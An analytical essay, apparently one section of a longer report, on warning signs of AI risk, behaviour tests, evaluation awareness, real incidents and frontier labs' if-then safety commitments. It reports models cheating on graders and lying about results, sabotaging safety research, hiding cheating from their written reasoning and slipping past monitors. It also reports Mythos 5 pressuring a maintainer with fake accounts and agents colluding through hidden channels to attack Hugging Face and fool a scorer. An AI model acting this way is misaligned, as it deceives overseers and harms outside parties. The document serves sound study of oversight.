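The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, the same test gave much lower figures for earlier models, so the increase is probably real.

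Tests like these can exaggerate a danger or understate it. An exercise without defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be in practice, and answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. But testers may also miss the best way to use a model, so a failed test doesn't rule out that an attacker with more time and better tools may later succeed with the same model.

Testing can also be dangerous. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one in July 2026. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Until then, the government lacked its own measurements of some of the abilities it most wanted to watch.

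### Tests of behaviour

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. To measure a propensity, researchers give a model an opportunity to cheat, deceive or sabotage, and count how often it does.

The results have been mixed. In tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the company's Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tested models in environments where they could take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

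peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly improved in environments it can recognise as traps. peralice had at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but some apparent mistakes by the automated grader turned out to be cases of Fable 5.2 lying about the numbers its own solution used. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming test that had exploitable flaws.

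Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this often reveals nothing. In AISI's experiments on cheating, models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. Models also need to write less than they used to. ifeng reports that, without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the most earlier models could manage was problems of about 6 minutes.

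The AISI study behind these figures, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Models that recognise tests

The main threat to all behaviour tests is that a model may notice it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, explains that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, which may hide abilities or tendencies that would appear in real use. A model's ability to work out its situation is useful for many tasks, so it tends to improve as the model's other abilities do.

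In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. ifeng takes the figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026).

A pass is then weaker evidence of safety, by the same rule the dam inspectors used. Suppose one model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and safe models pass a behaviour test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.4%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. A failure would raise the chance to 18%, compared with 61% if dangerous models did not recognise the test.

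The 96% figure is less alarming than it sounds in one respect, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, or without changing what it does. If it had the same suspicion just as often in real use, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide. That depends on whether the model can tell tests from real use, and AISI's figure covers only tests. Four older models, all among the leading models of 2025, did little better than chance at distinguishing real programming work from test sessions that researchers had built to resemble it closely.

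Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice. That was up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

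peralice offers one small measurement. In an environment where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a single environment, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect elsewhere may be smaller.

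A model can also mistake reality for a test. During AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but still calls the incident serious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

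Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI studied the incident. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognising a test may not.

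### Reports of real incidents

Incidents in the real world don't have this problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, such as fraud with faked voices. The World Internet Conference puts the monitor's totals at about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 6,900.

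These totals don't show that AI is becoming more dangerous at the same rate. A computer program sorts news reports into incidents, and the World Internet Conference warns that media coverage and changes in method can affect the count. As journalists become more interested in AI, they will report more of its failures. More people also use AI each year, so the number of incidents can rise even if each use becomes safer. The monitor is least likely to pick up failures that nobody outside the company hears about.

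Companies can search their own records, but what they find depends on how they search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with AI agents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as bad. That is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on its own AI, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged.

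### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI used to supply them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

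The agents soon worked out the codes that would count as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not set up this check. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' actions, and these fakes all appeared to be small trials.

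The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face's chief executive and OpenAI both called the break-in unprecedented, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Those who see it as a serious warning sign can point out that nobody told the agents to cooperate, and that they attacked despite knowing it was wrong. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could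 have. Capability tests usually measure one agent at a time, so they can miss what a group can do.

Others see the attack as a contained failure. Fortune (2026) reports that most of its 17,600 actions failed. The agents were trying to get a better test score, not money or power, and they were running without the protections used in released products. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company's production safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe.

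This is a good argument that an ordinary customer's agent is less likely to do the same thing. But the claim about safeguards is OpenAI's own, and the failure went beyond one test. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Like the space shuttle's safe landings, the small amount of damage is weak reassurance, because the agents were not supposed to be able to talk to one another at all.

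Three researchers carried out the investigation in six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to answer these questions after such incidents, which could take weeks or months. The answers would help show whether the behaviour came from a quirk of one training run, which OpenAI can probably fix, or from rewarding agents for finishing difficult tasks, in which case other companies' agents are likely to share it.

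### Repeated expert forecasts

When the same experts answer the same question several times, a change in their answers can also be a warning sign. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that gave the mid-2026 forecasts described earlier, works this way.

Changes between survey rounds are often more informative than the numbers themselves, because wording effects largely cancel out when the question stays the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks. But both dates were much earlier than in a similar survey a year before, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. A reader who trusts neither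 date could still reasonably conclude that AI had surprised researchers.

Experts' forecasts also depend partly on the other signs, since a forecaster may raise an estimate after seeing a new record on Epoch's index. They add information when experts know facts that aren't public or have thought harder about what the public facts mean. The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a panel may raise its estimates only after the change is obvious.

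### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore have to decide using incomplete and partly unreliable evidence. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, called this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to reduce the risk, especially if AI's abilities jump suddenly.

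A government can act on warning signs too early or too late. If it limits the computing power companies may use to train a model, developers could be getting the same abilities from much less within a few years, and the rule would then restrict the wrong companies. Waiting until criminals have used AI to make a biological weapon will give the government strong evidence of the danger, but only after an epidemic has begun.

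The *International AI Safety Report* mentions two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Early warning systems can trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears. Governments can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that missing evidence delays the release rather than the response to the risk. This requirement gives developers a reason to look for evidence, but also to look selectively for evidence that favours them.

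People usually expect to learn more by waiting, as the owner of the older dam did when waiting a month for a test result. With AI, waiting may also make some of the evidence less reliable. If models keep getting better at recognising tests and working without written reasoning, researchers could learn less from a behaviour test in 2028 than from the same test now. This is a much stronger reason to fund better tests and monitoring early than to impose costly restrictions.

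### Ranking risks by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, tries to identify which risks deserve attention while the evidence is still coming in. Its grid, described in an earlier section, rates a risk's urgency by how often harm is already happening, how fast it could spread and how long people have to intervene. It rates consequences by how many people a harm could affect, how long it could last and whether anyone can reverse it.

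The report ranks specific situations rather than whole categories, so two risks of the same type can get different responses. A wave of voice-cloning scam calls needs a quick response, because each fraud is limited but criminals can easily repeat it. Harm to education needs long-term monitoring. The report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. When these students lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower on an exam than students who had never used AI.

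A risk's priority can change with the evidence. A danger that researchers have seen only in controlled tests may reach the real world as the necessary abilities spread. If organisations build AI into important systems, mistakes may affect more people and leave less time for correction. Better safeguards can return a risk to routine management. The report recommends that officials reassess even a low-ranking risk if use expands substantially, if AI enters a setting where mistakes matter more, or if similar incidents cluster.

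This flexibility is sensible, but without numerical thresholds two officials could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a risk has moved. Ranking by urgency also favours harms that are already happening. The report places the most pressing current problems in crime, false information and failures of critical systems, where there are many incidents to count. According to the report, the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Officials would therefore have to judge whether the gravest risks have moved from signs that are harder to interpret than a count of frauds. The report partly allows for this by urging caution about superintelligent AI until developers have established that people can control it.

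### Signs that would lower concern

If seeing a sign should raise concern, not seeing it should lower concern at least a little. People who watch only for bad news will tend to overestimate a danger, so it helps to ask what good news would look like and whether anyone would notice it.

A slowdown in AI progress would be the easiest to notice, because Epoch and METR would record it in their normal work. If the best score on Epoch's index rose by 3 points in a year instead of 14, dangerous abilities would probably arrive later, and people would have more time to prepare. The slowdown would provide little evidence about how safe existing models are.

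Stronger safeguards would also be reassuring, and AISI tracks some of them. The time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but they still found a way around the rules of every system they tested. AISI also tracks how easily monitors can catch misbehaving agents, and by many of its measures this is getting harder.

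Low rates of cheating would mean much more if researchers also showed that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. peralice's experiment suggests one way to measure this, which is to run the same task with and without a sentence about testing. Developers could do this for each new model and publish the difference, along with results from tests that the model is unlikely to recognise. Anthropic already treats the problem as important. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known faults in its models' behaviour is low, and lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. But if cheema is right, the company has not published the estimate that outsiders most need.

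A falling rate of serious incidents would be the most direct sign of improvement, but no good public measure of that rate exists. The OECD's monitor counts news reports without dividing them by how much people use AI. If incidents rose by 50% while use tripled, the rate would halve, but the published total would suggest a growing danger. Measuring the rate would require records of how many hours AI agents work, what they have access to, and how often they do something seriously wrong or nearly do. Few governments can collect this information. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

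## Acting on AI warning signs: thresholds set in advance and decisions made in 2026

People who see a warning sign often argue about what it means until it is too late to respond. One remedy is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a specific action if a specific sign appears. Several AI companies have made such promises about frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to put matching safeguards in place.

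### Why decide beforehand

The managers who launched *Challenger* judged the damaged seals while under pressure to keep to a schedule. If NASA had decided before the first flight that any seal erosion would ground the shuttle until engineers could explain it, the managers could have launched only by openly breaking a rule.

An if-then commitment can also limit overreaction. In 1976, American officials could have promised to start swine flu vaccinations only if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix. Since it never did, almost nobody would have suffered side effects.

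A company that decides in advance how it will respond to warning signs has time to work out the cost-loss ratio of each measure and build the safeguards it may need. Outsiders can also check whether it kept its word.

If a company's promise to act on a warning sign is vague about which test counts or who decides, people will still argue about what to do when the sign appears. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to either halt for a long time or break its promise. It can also rewrite the promise as its models approach the threshold, when keeping it becomes hard. Some rewrites are improvements, because a threshold chosen years earlier may measure the wrong thing. Companies could make their good faith easier to judge by announcing each change several months before it takes effect.

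### What triggers what

The table gives the main triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that might cause a catastrophe | Anthropic keeps its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now |
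| | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automated research doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic logs and checks all critical development work, tests the models' behaviour and publishes the findings |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the High level | OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
| | A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI must also do so during development |
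| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a Tracked Capability Level | Google DeepMind assesses the risk and takes proportionate measures |
| | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Google DeepMind applies its most rigorous measures |

Anthropic has made the largest change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in a February 2026 update, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet.

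Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold in the table. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them. If one close competitor lacks strong safety measures, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

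Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. In terms of the cost-loss rule, if rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway, a pause prevents almost none of the loss, so it isn't worthwhile however likely the catastrophe is. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

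The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also reports that Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, defended the change by arguing that specific commitments had been a mistake and aspirational goals would work better. The new policy is probably a more honest description of what Anthropic would do, but it offers the least protection when several companies are racing, which is when the danger is likely to be greatest.

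Anthropic tightened other rules. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an independent trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside review. Anthropic must get such a review if the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

OpenAI loosened its framework earlier. It used to promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

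Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 the company made the framework stricter by adding tracked levels, so that it responds before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised its security standard against misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced non-government groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

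METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds that eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy is one of the eight, although its promise to halt is now much narrower than it was.

### How firm the thresholds are

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a doubling in the pace of progress counts only if AI plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic itself must judge whether the near-doubling that METR found in its models is close enough.

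OpenAI's thresholds have drawn similar complaints. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it can automate their work.

The timing of a change can also raise doubts. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a biological weapon is more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it, so few insiders could add much to the risk. That may well be right, but because the change came just before the release, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting a flaw in the standard or making it easier to meet.

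A commitment also needs staff to carry it out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### OpenAI's Astra model

In August 2026 a threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It was already pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release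 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

A vague threshold is less of a problem when a possible danger is enough reason to act, because nobody has to prove that the model has crossed the threshold. The cost-loss rule supports acting on a possible danger when the response is a few weeks' delay and the possible loss is a wave of attacks on critical systems.

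However, OpenAI's safeguards were not ready. According to Fortune (2026), the company had already paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which it discovered a week late. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

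OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, or $200 million for every $1 billion of monitored computing. If misbehaving agents could do $300 billion of damage, spending that $200 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the damage by more than 1 in 1,500. Such a small reduction seems plausible, given that OpenAI took a week to notice a real attack.

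The release is harder to judge. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave models tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

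But models can recognise tests, so a score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra leaves incriminating information out of its written reasoning more often than its predecessor did, and could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. The threshold led to better protection and a delay. But under the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, so the threshold gave nobody outside the company the power to stop the release. OpenAI promised in August to develop the framework further, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that it was still using the High and Critical levels in November.

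### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might soon surpass people at almost everything and that it would be absurd to see nothing to worry about. He also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and said that some people had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger measures would eventually be warranted, but said they would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. Until then, he wanted limited rules, because regulation can destroy economic value, backfire, or coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right.

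Amodei's position shifted in steps. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, he was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

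In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

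Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Amodei said a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

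The September evidence was the kind he had asked for in January, since the break-in was concrete and a danger 6–12 months away is imminent. The acceleration was less of a surprise, because he had written in January that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work. But he had never said how much evidence would be enough, so readers can't tell whether it met his old standard or he lowered the standard.

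The January standard also risked delaying action too long. Laws and international agreements take years, so a government that waits for imminent danger before starting on them will probably be late. Amodei's support for limited rules in the meantime partly made up for this, since such rules are a first step that reduces the risk without imposing much burden.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because Amodei believes people can build it safely. But Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve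 the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it; no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary decision, not as the result of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The delay is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for weakening that policy. If a pause by one company achieved nothing while its rivals carried on, the six-week delay would be wasted. Anthropic evidently thinks making its own model safer has some value whatever others do, which is an argument for stronger promises than it now makes.

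### Whether six weeks is too little or too much

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the essay but thought the measures were far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so training can use better methods when it starts in January.

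The AI Futures Project thinks more highly of an experiment by Anthropic, which will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group's forecasting model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and become able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next, and does so every time. Amodei wants legislation to set the period at 60–90 days. The group expects that to delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5–5 months respectively, and would prefer a longer wait.

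All these figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model. But even if the whole six weeks counted, it would be only 6–12% of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Two to three days would be less than 1%. So the main benefit of the delay must come from the security and alignment work Anthropic does before January.

Amodei's figures allow a rough check of whether the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a disaster would cost $300 billion and the delay costs $5 billion in lost business. The delay is worthwhile if the extra work cuts the chance of the disaster by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Protecting the weights of a very capable model from thieves might do that, but postponing the danger by a few days almost certainly would not. For an outcome as bad as extinction, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay.

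Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how long safety will take. The AI Futures Project believes that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China. It would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Amodei's theory that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top" by setting an example that rivals copy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and points out that leading the race also speeds it up.

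Other critics think the companies are exaggerating the danger or serving their own interests. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July letter called it virtue signalling and naive about China, and accused the companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. They also asked why the US government was needed to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

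The November delay partly answers that last question, since Anthropic did slow some work without a law requiring it. A costly delay is also better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though it isn't conclusive, because a company might present a delay it needed for other reasons as caution. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help outsiders find out whether that happened here.

The charge of naivety about China conflicts with the charge that the delay is trivial. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the delay really set them back six weeks, they would lose 12–23% of a lead that size, which is serious. If the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets progress back by only a few days, it hardly affects the lead, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to object.

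### Legal duties to assess and report

The main reason to put some duties into law is that a company weighing only its own losses will do too little to protect outsiders.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet the California and EU requirements.

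The two state laws mainly apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the claim that large companies support such rules to burden small ones. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the exemption spares them compliance costs.

No federal law yet imposes similar duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei's outline for legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

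Assessments and incident reports burden companies much less than a slowdown would, so they are worth requiring even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. But a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in, so under a 15-day reporting limit that starts on discovery, officials might not have heard of it for three weeks. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents would make the reporting requirement more useful.

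### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

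Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

The cost-loss rule can justify telling people to hurry while also saying that there is no immediate threat. Most organisations will have to adopt the new standards eventually, so acting now costs them only the extra expense of switching early. Suppose a bank would pay $5 million more to switch three years ahead of schedule, and would lose $1 billion if criminals broke its encryption in the meantime. It should switch early if the chance of such a break is above 0.5%. Shutting down its online services until the switch is complete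 might cost $400 million, which would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%. Officials who put the chance at a few percent should recommend an early switch and no shutdown, as they in effect did.

Some of the harm may also begin before anyone can exploit the weaknesses, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. A government that must keep secrets for decades therefore has less time to respond than a shop that processes card payments.

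Withholding the methods gives defenders time, though probably not much. Two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, which suggests that others with similar models could too. If Chinese models are 6–12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, the methods may not stay secret far beyond 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their cryptography by then, but large organisations often need years to do so. Secrecy also makes it harder for those organisations to set priorities, because they don't know which of their systems are exposed. The British confirmation helps because people don't have to rely only on the word of two companies that benefit from looking powerful.

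The price of Bitcoin fell sharply despite the official reassurance. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) passes on a report that the findings do not break a standard widely used in online finance. This did little to reassure owners of Bitcoin, which relies on a different kind of cryptography and has no central authority that can order a switch.

Bitcoin's price could have fallen without investors panicking. If they came to think that Bitcoin was five percentage points more likely to become worthless, a fall of about 5% would be proportionate, even if the danger were years away. A much larger fall would suggest that they thought a break was far more likely than officials did, or that they were selling because they expected others to sell. The companies could have reduced the uncertainty by listing widely used systems that were safe, but each system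 they listed would also have narrowed attackers' search.
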